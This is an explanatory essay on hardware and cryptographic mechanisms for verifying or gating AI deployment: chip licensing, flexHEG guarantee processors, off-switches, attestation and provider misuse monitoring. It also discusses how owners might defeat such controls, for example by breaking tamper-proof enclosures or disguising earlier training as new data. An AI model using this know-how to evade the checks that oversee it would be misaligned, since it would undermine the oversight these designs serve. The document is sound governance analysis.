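# Technical mechanisms for controlling AI deployment without centralised surveillance

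## What has to be controlled, and what counts as surveillance

Deploying AI means running a trained model to serve users or do work, including inside the company that made it. Researchers and companies have proposed various technologies to check or limit deployment. Some would put a rule-checking processor inside each AI chip (a chip specialised for training or running AI models). Others would monitor a data centre's network traffic or power draw, prove mathematically which model produced an answer, or issue credentials to the people and programs that use a model. All aim to let someone establish which AI systems are running, where and for what, without one authority collecting everyone's prompts, code and identities.

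If some uses of AI are dangerous enough to forbid, such as help with a biological weapon, somebody has to detect those uses or make them impossible. A dangerous request looks like any other until someone reads it, so the obvious method is to read every request and identify who sent it. This is centralised surveillance, in which one authority routinely collects the content of many people's AI use or their identities. Many people who would accept a ban on dangerous uses would object to enforcing it this way.

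### The case for watching everyone

The best-known argument for ubiquitous monitoring is in Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its present "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from acting, no institution reliably solves global coordination problems, and motives vary so widely that a few people would destroy civilisation even if they suffered badly for it. He defines devastation as harm at least as bad as the death of 15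 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP lasting over a decade.

Bostrom gets from there to surveillance through a thought experiment in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Secrecy would fail because other scientists would rediscover the method, and confiscation would fail because glass is everywhere. Punishment would deter most people, but Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million could not be deterred, and civilisation could not survive if each of them destroyed a city. The remaining option is interception, which requires the state to see preparations as they begin. He sketches a system in which everyone wears a "freedom tag", a necklace of cameras and microphones, while AI software interprets the feed in real time and passes anything suspicious to a human officer. He estimates that if the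 cost fell to about $140 per person per year, monitoring the whole world would take less than 1 per cent of its GDP. Governments could not safely wait for the danger to appear, because the system would take years to build and they might have only hours or days of warning.

Bostrom warns that a surveillance system built in advance and kept on standby is "turnkey totalitarianism", a risk even if nobody intends to use it. As a partial remedy, he proposes "structured transparency", in which several independent parties must consent before the system operates and each decision-maker sees only the information she legitimately needs. He leaves open whether this is achievable in practice and does not judge whether the system's benefits would outweigh its risks. He told Cherwell, the Oxford student newspaper, that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance" but observes what a general protection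 would require.

Bostrom's argument for surveillance applies only partly to AI, because it relies heavily on his example of a weapon made from materials such as glass and batteries. He grants that restricting materials works well against some threats, but it fails in this example because every house already contains the ingredients. The most capable AI models need data centres full of specialised chips, which are closer to enriched uranium than to glass, so checks on these scarce chips could replace some of the surveillance that would otherwise require everyone to wear a camera. His argument applies much more strongly to small models that run on ordinary computers.

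### Verification as a way out

*Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* (Ammann, 2025), written for the Institute for Progress, a think tank, rejects the choice that readers usually take from Bostrom. Ammann describes the present options as forgoing oversight and risking misuse, or overseeing intrusively and sacrificing privacy. She argues that new hardware on AI chips would remove this trade-off by letting people prove particular claims about their AI use without revealing anything else. She compares the AI market to the used-car market before the odometer, when buyers hesitated because they couldn't tell how worn a car was. The odometer let the market thrive by giving buyers one trustworthy number that didn't disclose where the car had been.

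The comparison is a good one, but an odometer measures something simple. Most of the claims on Ammann's list concern the chip or the model: how much computing a training run used, where a chip is, whether a model passed a safety test. She also promises users a way to prove "no misuse", which is far harder to measure, since the same model on the same chip in the same building can help a vaccine researcher or a poisoner. No finished device exists yet, and she proposes a three-year public programme, at around $30 million, to build a prototype. Her claim is therefore best read as a research bet that an overseer can get many of the facts it needs without seeing the rest of the data.

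### What providers do now

Companies that offer AI models as a service currently hold most of the control over deployment. They keep accounts and logs, screen prompts, and reserve some capabilities for approved customers. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, state that the company monitors use and may withdraw access from people who break its rules. Business Today's *ChatGPT can suspend accounts over CSAM requests* reports that when ChatGPT identifies a request for child sexual abuse material, it stops the conversation and shows a warning, and OpenAI may suspend the account, subject to appeal. The measure applies to personal accounts but not to business or education workspaces.

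Companies sometimes pass this information to the police. Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, relaying a 2026 Wall Street Journal investigation, put OpenAI's referrals to law enforcement at roughly 15 to 30 a year. Its investigators had pushed for many more, while its lawyers argued for users' privacy. In one case the company's leaders decided against alerting the police about a user who, months later, allegedly killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, later noted that OpenAI had given no baseline for the new figure. The two counts may not cover the same things, but if they do, the rate rose more than twentyfold, and a decision inside one company was enough to cause the increase.

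Business customers have more bargaining power over their data, and AI companies' products now handle the dilemma differently. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic was requiring business customers to accept 30 days of data retention to use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Under OpenAI's zero data retention arrangement, by contrast, the company does not keep prompts and responses after processing a request, so its safety checks judge each request alone. OpenAI's *Our commitment to zero data retention* acknowledges that some serious risks only show across several interactions, and the company therefore previewed a system called Private Safety Processing.

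Help Net Security's *OpenAI previews privacy-focused system for detecting AI misuse* (2026) describes a system that keeps customers' content on infrastructure they control, or on OpenAI's infrastructure under encryption keys they control. Software scans related interactions for patterns of misuse and sends OpenAI a signal naming the type of activity, without the text. The exception is images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, which OpenAI may keep for manual review. Customers who want to contest a decision can investigate the alert in their own records and choose what to share. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* pointed out that OpenAI had said little about how the system would handle false alarms.

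A provider that stores and reviews named users' conversations is conducting surveillance, at least of its own users. Private Safety Processing, if it works as OpenAI describes, is not surveillance, because the content stays with the customer. But software still scans all of it, and the customer has to rely on OpenAI's account of how narrow the signal is. The United Nations brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) argues more generally that self-reporting by developers does not replace outside checks.

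Provider controls also cover only the provider's own service. They do not restrict the provider's staff in the way they restrict customers, and they give one government no assurance about another's data centres. They also do not apply to open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter.

### Chips, models and users

A control can act on the chip that does the computing, on the model, or on the user and any agent (an AI program that takes actions on someone's behalf). Controls also differ in timing. Verification means checking afterwards whether somebody kept to a rule, while gating means setting a technical condition that a chip, model or agent must meet before it can act.

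| | Verify afterwards | Gate beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | Report how much computing it did last month | Stop working without a current licence |
| Model | Prove that an answer came from the declared model | Leave a dangerous skill out of the model |
| User or agent | Trace an action to the person answerable for it | Turn away an agent that carries no credential |

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) belongs mostly in the left-hand column because it describes hardware that could support private but checkable reports of how much computing a job used, or of which deployments took place. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) describes a gate, a set of security blocks made from standard circuit components inside the chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) makes a similar distinction between international agreements based on verification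 and those based on a set of rules in the hardware.

Whether verification or gating is better depends on the harm. Bostrom observes that excessive carbon emissions build up slowly, so a state can hold polluters to account afterwards and tolerate a few who escape. It can't take that approach to mass destruction, where a single act does the harm. Likewise, for AI, verification suits harms that accumulate or that deterrence can prevent, and gating suits harms that a single undetected use could cause. However, a false alarm in a gate immediately stops someone's lawful work, whereas in a verification system it leads to a dispute. Gating also gives whoever controls it power over everyone who needs its approval.

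### Hashes, commitments, signatures and attestation

Most of these mechanisms rest on a few ideas from cryptography. Suppose, for example, that a company tells a regulator its data centre ran nothing in March except one approved medical model. The company is the prover, because it makes the claim, and the regulator is the verifier, because it checks the claim. The company has a log of everything its chips ran, but does not want to publish it, for good commercial reasons.

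A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 64 characters. Changing one comma in the March log produces a very different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same one.

That makes a commitment possible. At the end of March the company sends the regulator *c = H(r, m)*, where *H* is the hash function, *m* is the log and *r* is a long random number that the company keeps secret. The regulator learns nothing about the log from *c*. (Without *r*, it could hash one likely log after another until one matched.) When the regulator asks to check the log in June, the company hands over *m* and *r*, and the regulator computes the hash again. If anyone has edited the log since March, the result will not match *c*. The commitment can show that the log has not changed since March, but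 not that it was true or complete.

The June check can be done without giving the regulator the log. *AI Verification* (Harack 2026) outlines a scheme in which the prover opens its commitments inside a neutral data centre that both sides oversee. A program that both have inspected examines the data there, and only the result leaves. The verifier may also have secrets to protect. For example, a test of whether a model understands biological weapons contains dangerous knowledge, and a prover who has seen the questions can train a model to pass it.

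A digital signature ties a message to whoever holds a particular secret key. The holder uses the key to compute a string from the message, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the string was computed from that message with that secret key. If each chip signs its own log entries, the company cannot add fake ones, though it might still leave entries out.

Attestation combines the hash with the signature. A chip hashes the software it has loaded and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer built in. In current designs, a sealed part of the processor does this. The regulator compares the hash with that of the approved medical software. A match shows that the chip loaded the approved software and reveals nothing about any patient. But the regulator has to trust the manufacturer, and trust that nobody has extracted the key. Zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement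 is true without revealing anything else, could remove the need for this trust, but for AI they still take a great deal of computation.

### Four questions and four stages

Privacy and control both come in degrees, so a mechanism that protects one fact may expose another. Four questions bring out the differences:

- What does it check?
- What does it disclose, and to whom?
- Who can change its rules?
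- What does it miss?

These questions resemble the scheme in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (2020), which breaks an information flow into privacy of inputs and outputs, verification of both, and the authority to modify the flow. That authority is easy to neglect. If a single party can rewrite a scanner's list, a scanner that reports only one type of misuse today could report another tomorrow without users noticing. The question about gaps addresses the opposite risk, that a check covers too little, because even a perfectly private check on declared chips does little about undeclared ones.

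As of December 2026, proposals also range across four stages of development: design on paper, laboratory test, working prototype, and use in products. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is at the paper stage. It specifies a system that discloses only information both sides have agreed on, lets no confidential data leave the monitored building even in encrypted form, and in principle uses off-the-shelf parts. The paper includes a request for readers to find flaws in the design before anyone builds it. Ammann's programme would aim for a working prototype, which she defines as a demonstration in a relevant environment.

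Some components are already on sale. Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips support confidential computing, which runs private computations in sealed hardware. Harack reports that the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have demonstrated mutually inspected code running on private data from more than one organisation. He thinks this is probably good enough for commercial models, but he would not rely on it against a determined great power. No complete system exists, but in *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack and colleagues (2025) judge that verifying compliance with rules on AI development and deployment in data centres is possible within a few years if governments and industry make a serious effort. They are much less hopeful about mobile devices in sensitive domains such as weapons, where the political obstacles are severe.

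## A rule-checking processor built into each AI chip

Ammann, who made the odometer comparison, also co-wrote a much more detailed design for hardware of this kind. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne, Ammann and Dalrymple, 2024) proposed sealing each powerful AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure together with a small second processor, which would check the chip's work against a set of rules. The original idea came from David Dalrymple. A three-part series on the design, commissioned by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government research funder, followed in April 2025.

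The device is called a flexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantee. It is flexible because its rules are software, so an update can change them years after the chip leaves the factory. This is both the main worry about the design and its main attraction, since nobody knows what rules AI will need in ten years.

### The guarantee processor and the secure enclosure

The second processor, called the guarantee processor, would be a general-purpose computer far simpler than the AI chip beside it. It would read the data and instructions going in and out of the chip, check them against its rules, and sign a certificate stating the result. A verifier who receives only the certificate might learn that a model took less than a certain amount of computing to train, without learning the exact amount or seeing any code. The guarantee processor could also block the chip from operating.

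The main difficulty is working out what a chip is doing. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) compares several methods. A developer could give an auditor detailed logs, which is simple but reveals a lot. Software could infer from patterns of power use and communication whether a job breaks a rule, but it would sometimes be wrong. The paper recommends putting the most ambitious research into a different method, in which the developer's software reports each operation as the chip performs it, and the guarantee processor recomputes a random sample to check that the results match. An Nvidia Blackwell chip has 192 main computing units, so a guarantee processor that could double-check one of them would need roughly 1/192 of the chip's computing power.

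The design needs a secure enclosure, because the safeguards are useless if the chip's owner can open the box and rewire it. A tamper-evident enclosure is enough for verification, since an inspector can see later that somebody opened it. Enforcing a rule about future use requires a tamper-responsive enclosure, which disables the chip before an intruder can get around the rule. In one design, a fine conductive mesh runs through the walls. Breaking the mesh changes its electrical properties, and the device then erases its secret keys and can destroy the chip by blowing fuses inside it. A battery keeps the sensors working when the power is off.

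Enclosures of this quality already protect smaller devices. At the time of the 2025 series, four products from IBM and Private Machines held the highest rating under FIPS 140, a US standard for cryptographic hardware, and nobody had publicly broken them. Petrie and Aarne think a state could probably break the best enclosures available, though they find the cost per device difficult to estimate. For a large data centre, that cost matters more than whether a break is possible, because an expensive attack that works on one chip at a time might extract that chip's secrets but could not easily disable the rules on a hundred thousand chips.

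### Placing the processor in the path of the data

A guarantee processor plugged in beside the AI chip depends on readings that pass through other components, and a capable owner might falsify those readings. In what Petrie and Aarne call the interlock design, data and instructions can reach the AI chip only through the guarantee processor, or through a buffer that it can read directly. The interlock decrypts data arriving at the enclosure, checks or records them, and passes them to the chip. Results return through the interlock, which encrypts them before they leave. The verifier must therefore trust the interlock, but not the proprietary design of the chip behind it.

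The interlock also shows how chips work together. A single chip in a huge training run mostly multiplies matrices, as it would in many harmless jobs, and the size of the whole job becomes visible only in the traffic between chips. The guarantee processors therefore set up encrypted clusters:

1. The operator declares which devices will send data to which others, giving each device's unique ID.
2. Each guarantee processor finds its own recipients in the declaration and looks up their public keys. (Anyone can encrypt a message with a device's public key, but only that device can decrypt it.)
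3. It generates a random session key, encrypts this with each recipient's public key, and sends it to them.
4. The recipients decrypt the session key and load it into the hardware that will decrypt incoming data.
5. The sender encrypts everything it sends with the session key, so a chip outside the declared cluster cannot read any of it.

How much this discloses depends on the second step, which can work in two ways on the same hardware. If each device looks up the keys in a locally stored table, nobody outside the data centre learns anything. If it instead asks an external authority for the keys and for permission to connect, the authority learns how the operator has arranged its clusters and can limit their size.

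Encryption takes computing power, and Petrie and Aarne estimate how much. They assume about 75 operations per byte, and an Nvidia H100 chip can perform 1.98 × 10¹⁵ simple operations per second, so the share of its capacity needed is:

*share = bytes per second × 75 ÷ (1.98 × 10¹⁵)*

For the fast links between neighbouring chips, which carry 900 gigabytes per second, this comes to about 3 per cent. Encrypting all traffic to the chip's memory would take about 11 per cent, but encrypting the slower connection to the wider network would take only 0.5 per cent. The interlock therefore takes a much smaller share at the edge of the server than deep inside the chip.

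Servers already have a component at that edge, the network interface controller, which connects them to the rest of the data centre. Modern versions contain programmable processors and encryption hardware, and Amazon uses its own version as a security boundary in its Nitro system. Petrie and Aarne consider the network controller the most promising part for outsiders to turn into a guarantee processor, since data-centre operators can swap it without redesigning the AI chip. However, it handles traffic between servers, not between the chips inside a server. It can read the chips' memory to compensate, but a sophisticated owner might be able to falsify what it reads. The largest cloud companies have also built their own network hardware, which would be costly to replace.

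### Counting operations across many chips

Petrie and Aarne work through one rule in detail, a limit on the number of arithmetic operations that go into a model. Regulators use this number as a rough measure of a model's capability. Ordinary bookkeeping can miss a violation. For example, a company could claim that 80 per cent of its data centre is serving users and 20 per cent is training models, when all of it is training one model. Checking a claim about deployment therefore also means checking that the same chips are not doing something else.

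Simply adding up totals would count some work twice. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. B reports a total of 3,000. If A adds this to its own 2,000, it gets 5,000, although the chips have performed only 3,000 operations between them. To avoid this, each interlock keeps a log with a separate entry for every chip whose work could have influenced its data:

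| Event | Log at A | Log at B |
|---|---|---|
| A performs 2,000 operations | A: 2,000 | (empty) |
| A sends its result to B | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000 |
| B performs 1,000 operations | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000; B: 1,000 |
| B sends its result to A | A: 2,000; B: 1,000 | A: 2,000; B: 1,000 |

The sender's log travels just ahead of the data. For each chip *i*, the recipient keeps the higher of its own figure and the sender's, and the total is the sum of the entries:

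*new entry(i) = max(own entry(i), received entry(i))*

At the start, the operator switches every chip off and on to clear its memory, and each count begins at zero. A log covering a million chips would take up about 30 megabytes, far less than the gigabytes the chips normally exchange.

The method fails if earlier work can enter the cluster disguised as ordinary data. A half-trained model brought in as "training data" would arrive with a count of zero. To prevent this, an auditor could inspect samples of the incoming data and vouch for the hash that the interlock recorded. Another remedy is to delay outside data. With a limit of 10²⁶ operations per run and a three-month delay, a developer trying to reach 10²⁷ by restarting from its own earlier results would need about 30 months. Chatbot users cannot wait three months for a reply, so a deployed service would depend on the design's allowance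 for small amounts of unexplained data, which are added to a running total.

Counts like these can also help show that a data centre ran no secret jobs. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called compute accounting, which combines the certificates for every declared job in a data centre. If those jobs add up to everything the chips could have done, no capacity was left for a secret one. The method works only for chips that the verifier knows about.

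### Running only approved models

The same device could restrict which models run. In the arrangement that Petrie and colleagues call controlled deployment, a developer trains a model on flexHEG chips, and the guarantee processors encrypt its parameters before letting them leave. Only approved devices hold the decryption keys. Those devices run the model with its safeguards in place, such as a filter against misuse, and do not release the parameters to anyone, including the chips' owner. Because the model runs on users' own hardware, the developer does not see their prompts. In *flexHEG*, a talk on the requirements for the device, Dalrymple (2025) added that the developer could not later revoke this access, unlike access to a service it hosts itself.

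A stricter version would use a list of approved models, each signed by an authority together with its safeguards. The guarantee processor would allow these combinations to run even on a chip without a licence for general use. Petrie and colleagues point out that if authorities signed the most popular models, most chips serving users could work this way, and only people who wanted to use their chips for something else would have to apply for permission. The authority would approve the software without needing to know who used it or what they typed.

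A permanent approval could remain in force after a model is found to be dangerous. The device also cannot tell a harmful purpose from a harmless one, so approving a model means approving most of what people can do with it. A model trained elsewhere can run on any chip that has no guarantee processor. FlexHEGs are expected to govern only the models that need the most computing power.

### Open designs and no covert channel

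In 2024 Petrie and colleagues promised that the device would never "phone home", meaning that it would send out only what the owner had reviewed and permitted. It should even work in a data centre with no outside connection. Dalrymple makes this part of the definition of a flexHEG. The owner must be able to rely on the device not to become a tool of covert surveillance, whatever updates it later receives, and all its core functions must work over a link that lets data in but not out. For example, a chip could check its location by receiving signed satellite signals without transmitting anything.

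Owners and governments could not rely on such promises if the design were secret. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) note speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. They therefore want the guarantee processor's design and code to be open source, so that outsiders could study them and compare them with scans of randomly selected chips. Rival states might still each want their own processor in every box. Publication helps less with the enclosure, because physical security is less developed than cryptography and its subtle weaknesses are harder to find.

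Dalrymple originally imagined a device that enforced its rules entirely by itself, so that no authority would need to know who owned a chip or where it was. In the 2025 series, Petrie and colleagues, including Dalrymple, think this is unlikely to work, at least at first. Many rules concern things a chip cannot detect, such as intent, so owners would have to report some information. Complete trust in an untried enclosure would also be unjustified, so inspectors would have to visit, and they would need a register of chips, owners and addresses. The device would still have no covert channel, but the authorities would know a good deal about who has the chips.

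### Who could change the rules

Phones and laptops accept an update only if the manufacturer has signed it. A flexHEG would require signatures from at least *k* of *n* listed parties. The guarantee processor would hash the new software, check the signatures, ignore duplicates and any from parties not on the list, and install the update only if at least *k* valid signatures remained. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a small change to a number within an agreed range might need a simple majority, while a new system might need a larger one. An update could also change the list of signers or the value of *k*, so one government might control the rules at first and share control with others later, without anyone replacing the chips.

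An owner could avoid a new rule by not installing it. To prevent this, the chip could require a new licence periodically, and each licence would specify the oldest version of the rules that the chip may use. Petrie and Aarne give the example of a three-month licence, which would let an owner ignore a new rule for up to three months. Dalrymple wants rules that can change as often as every ten minutes, so that governments could respond to an AI emergency. That would leave owners almost no time to examine or contest a new rule before it took effect.

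To guard against abuse of this power, the rules in the original design would include permanent limits on future rules, such as a ban on ever requiring chips to report to a government. Dalrymple still listed this as a requirement in February 2025. Two months later, the series he co-wrote described it as most likely not feasible, at least in early versions. Somebody would first have to define "phoning home" or "backdoor" precisely enough for a machine to recognise any future rule that amounted to one. The part of the software that enforced the limits could never change, so it would have to be right from the start.

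The paper also proposes a more modest protection, a baseline set of rules to which any chip could always return. This baseline, which the paper compares to a bill of rights, might allow all computing on clusters too small to be dangerous, for example. But nobody could force owners to accept a correction to the baseline, so any loophole would be permanent.

### Could it enforce oppressive rules?

A processor that can stop a chip from training a dangerous model can also stop it from running a model that criticises the government. The update process accepts either rule if it has enough signatures. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a global system for controlling AI chips "would have significant potential for abuse", and that whoever sets the rules could exercise great power very cheaply.

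The main reply is that several major states should have to approve every rule, which would keep the rules to matters of shared concern. This would protect people from one government's political aims, but not from rules that suit all the governments whose signatures are required, since the people who use the chips don't sign the rules.

The paper also argues that nobody will build a comprehensive system unless major states come to see AI as being as dangerous as nuclear technology, and that states which believe this will impose some oversight anyway, so the realistic alternative to flexHEGs would be a more intrusive system. This is persuasive about a future emergency, but less so about the years before one, when governments might require the hardware for narrower reasons, such as export controls, and then keep it for other uses.

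The paper concludes that the best way to preserve the spirit of the original design is probably to give up enforcement and use flexHEGs only for verification, with no forced updates. The device could not then stop its owner from doing anything. A government could still pass a law requiring owners to produce certificates, and the law could be a bad one, but owners would know what it required and could challenge it or refuse to comply. However, the device would detect a catastrophic use only after it had happened.

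### Three ways to build it

Petrie and Aarne compare building the guarantee processor into new chips, adding it to existing ones, and reprogramming processors that the chips already contain. (They also discuss sealed software environments, which exist today and can verify but not enforce.)

| Version | Security | Whose help it needs | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated into the chip or its circuit board | Best, because signals inside a chip are hard to alter | The chip's manufacturer, throughout | 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older chips at the frontier |
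| Retrofitted, for example as a new network controller | Weaker, because an attacker can more easily separate it from the chip | Data-centre operators, and less from the chip's manufacturer | 2 to 4 years if integration is easy |
| Firmware (low-level code) for existing processors | Limited to the protections already on the chip, and harder for outsiders to audit | The manufacturer of the component, which must sign the code | 2 to 4 years on the same condition |

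The estimate for the integrated version adds the one to four years needed to put the device in all the leading chip designs to the 2.7 to 3.9 years that a new generation of chips takes to make the old one obsolete for frontier work. The authors wanted flexHEGs ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the data centres that companies planned to build before 2030. An integrated version begun in April 2025 would miss that date because it could not displace older chips until about the end of 2028.

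Developing a version based on the network controller would cost an estimated $10 million to $100 million. The estimates for its parts add up to roughly 50 to 90 person-years of work, not including the work of combining them into a single system. The largest item is an open-source guarantee processor, at 10 to 40 person-years.

The complete device exists only as a design. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), written by outside researchers, describes flexHEGs as "conceptual hardware modules". The 2024 report mentions work on a proof of concept made from off-the-shelf components for less than $5,000 per unit. Most of that money pays for the AI processor, and the builders did not intend the device to meet the full security requirements. Petrie and Aarne refer to an existing prototype that takes detailed measurements of a chip's power use. Neither is a test of whether a sealed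 AI chip can enforce rules against a determined owner.

### Open engineering questions

At an August 2024 workshop, specialists in hardware security, machine learning and policy considered what such a test would have to settle. Aidan O'Gara and colleagues reported the findings in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, which covers chip-based controls in general. Security hardware normally protects a device's owner from outsiders, but here the owner may be the attacker, with physical access to the chip and years to work on it. Much of the research on tamper protection concerns smart cards and other small, low-power chips. Engineers have not yet extensively tested the existing protections on AI chips, which draw hundreds of watts. Some of the laboratory equipment used to attack chips is also getting cheaper.

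Heat makes the enclosure harder to design. One Nvidia B200 chip gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, which has to escape through walls that keep tools out. Chips in large clusters also break down regularly, and the sensors may not distinguish a technician opening an enclosure for repairs from an attacker. Petrie and Aarne suggest putting spare chips in each enclosure so that nobody has to open it, which works better for some network layouts than for others.

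O'Gara and colleagues warn that even rare false alarms could disrupt a large cluster. If, for example, each enclosure gave a false alarm once in ten years, a data centre with 100,000 enclosures would have about 27 false alarms a day. If each one destroyed a chip, the operator would lose about 10,000 working chips a year. Erasing only the keys would be cheaper to recover from, but less secure against an owner who wants to keep using the chip.

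The workshop also left open how to limit cluster size. Management software can monitor the whole cluster, but its operator can tamper with it fairly easily. Individual chips and network switches are harder to tamper with, but they receive information only about the devices directly connected to them. Developers are also getting better at training one model across several sites, so a limit on each cluster may matter less over time.

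Delay makes all these problems worse, because manufacturers keep producing chips without such a device, and those chips will remain in use. O'Gara and colleagues therefore consider mechanisms that need major changes to chip designs less promising, and place a high value on anything operators can add to the chips they already have. For flexHEGs, this means starting with the retrofitted or firmware versions, which a determined owner could defeat most easily.

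## Chips that must renew a licence or prove their location

A control in a chip's firmware can stop the chip when its licence runs out, or help show that the chip is still in the country where its exporter sent it, without examining what the chip computes. Neither job needs a guarantee processor, so manufacturers could add these controls much sooner than a flexHEG. They are also much cruder, because a chip with a valid licence in a permitted country can run any model for anyone.

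### Licences that run out

James Petrie, one of the designers of the flexHEG, worked out a licensing scheme in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024), developing an idea from two earlier groups of researchers. In this scheme, called offline licensing, a licence is a small file signed by a regulator. It contains the ID of one chip, a licence number, and an allowance of clock cycles (the ticks of the chip's internal clock). The firmware then does the following:

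1. When the chip starts, the firmware looks for an unused licence in the chip's memory.
2. It checks the regulator's signature, the chip's ID, and that the licence number is higher than any the chip has used before.
3. It permanently records the licence number and adds the allowance to a meter.
4. The meter counts down with each clock cycle. At zero, the chip stops until it has another licence.

The chip never has to contact the regulator. Its owner can apply by email and load the licences by hand, so the scheme also works in a data centre with no outside connection.

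Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ clock cycles, which a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second would use in just under a week. He chose cycles because every AI chip can count them and because they correspond closely to time. Limits on AI training usually count arithmetic operations instead, and a chip performs many of these in each cycle. A chip doing 10¹⁵ operations a second would do this many in a week of 604,800 seconds:

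*10¹⁵ × 604,800 ≈ 6 × 10²⁰ operations*

A training run of 10²⁶ operations would therefore need about 165,000 weekly licences, enough to run 10,000 chips at full speed for more than 16 weeks. A regulator who became alarmed halfway through could withhold the remaining licences.

Running a finished model takes far less computation than training it. The usual estimate is two operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word), so one chip's weekly allowance could produce up to 30 billion tokens from a model with 10 billion parameters. Someone misusing the model might need only a few thousand tokens. Licensing is therefore a poor defence against a single dangerous use, though it can limit how much AI a company runs.

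Petrie estimates that engineers could build a proof of concept in three months, and that a firmware update could bring licensing to new and existing chips within a year. Nvidia's public documents suggest that its H100 chip already has the main security features the scheme needs, including a block on returning to older firmware. The protected memory may hold records of only tens or hundreds of licences. With room for 50, a chip in service for five years would need licences lasting more than five weeks each, which would slow the response to an emergency. Owners might also save licences for use during a halt, so Petrie suggests that regulators ask for attestation that a chip has used its old licences before they issue new ones. A skilled attacker with physical access could still defeat the firmware, though probably not cheaply on thousands of chips.

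The regulator receives the chips' IDs but sees no prompts or code. It may also ask who owns the chips, where they are and what they are for, which would gradually give it a register of AI chips and their owners. The regulator controls the supply of licences, while the manufacturer controls the firmware that checks them. Petrie thinks the manufacturer should not decide who gets a licence, partly because it might approve doubtful customers to avoid bad publicity.

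### Thousands of locks on one chip

Firmware licensing has a few points of failure, and an attacker who defeats one may unlock the whole chip. Petrie's later design, in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, spreads the lock across thousands of small circuits called security blocks. Each controls a simple but essential function, such as sending data left or right. To use the chip without permission, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them.

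Each block generates a random number, which the owner passes to whoever authorises the chip's use. The authoriser signs that number, and the block checks the signature before adding to its allowance. Because the number is new each time, the owner cannot reuse an old licence. The allowance returns to zero whenever the chip loses power. Petrie calls this a dead man's switch. Nobody has to send an "off" signal, which might never reach a smuggled chip in a shielded room.

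A block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need 400 million, or 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion in an H100. In the main version the blocks store only a public key, so the chip holds no secret for an attacker to extract. Petrie's main aim is to stop a secret billion-dollar project from unlocking more than 10,000 chips. He treats stopping a government with physical access to the chips as a more ambitious goal.

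The public key is part of the circuit, so a software update cannot change who authorises the chip. This protects owners from a secret change of control, but it also means that lost or stolen signing keys cannot be replaced. If the authorisers lost every copy, the chips would stop permanently. Anyone who copied the keys could issue unlimited licences. Petrie recommends keeping several backups and dividing the power to sign among independent parties. He also recommends making each licence last for days, so that a network failure would not immediately stop the chips.

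Nobody has announced a chip with these blocks. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes enforcement inside the hardware as largely theoretical.

### Buterin's soft pause

In his January 2025 essay *d/acc*, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, proposed a licence that contains no chip ID. He first recommends legal liability for harm caused by AI. If that proved too weak, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two at a critical moment.

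Under one scheme, each industrial AI chip would come with a small trusted chip that let it run only if three signatures arrived each week. The signatures would come from major international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties. The same signatures would work on every device, so these bodies could publish them for anyone to copy. This scheme discloses less than any other for controlling chips, because the signing bodies would not need to know who owned a chip, where it was or what it was doing.

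Buterin argues that the power to pause would do developers little harm until somebody used it. He exempts consumer hardware and thinks the nuisance of going online every week would discourage governments from extending the scheme to laptops. Random inspections could check that data centres had installed the device. The signatures would need protection against reuse. In Petrie's off-switch, each block sends out a fresh random number, but a signature shared by every chip cannot be tied to a number from one of them. Chips would need another way to recognise an old signature, such as a protected clock.

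Buterin calls the plan a stopgap, because a task that needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years. His proposal is only a few paragraphs long, and he does not name the international bodies or explain how they would be chosen.

### All three signatures, or any two

Buterin's rule requires all three bodies to sign. A common alternative accepts any two. If a chip needs *k* signatures from *n* bodies, any *n − k + 1* of them can halt it by not signing.

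| | All three must sign | Any two must sign |
|---|---|---|
| Who can permit | All three together | Any two |
| Who can halt | Any one, by not signing | Any two, by not signing |
| A hostile government captures one signer | It can halt every chip, but cannot keep chips running if another signer objects | It needs one ally, either to halt the chips or to keep them running |
| One signer loses its key | Every chip stops when the week ends | Chips keep running while the other two agree |

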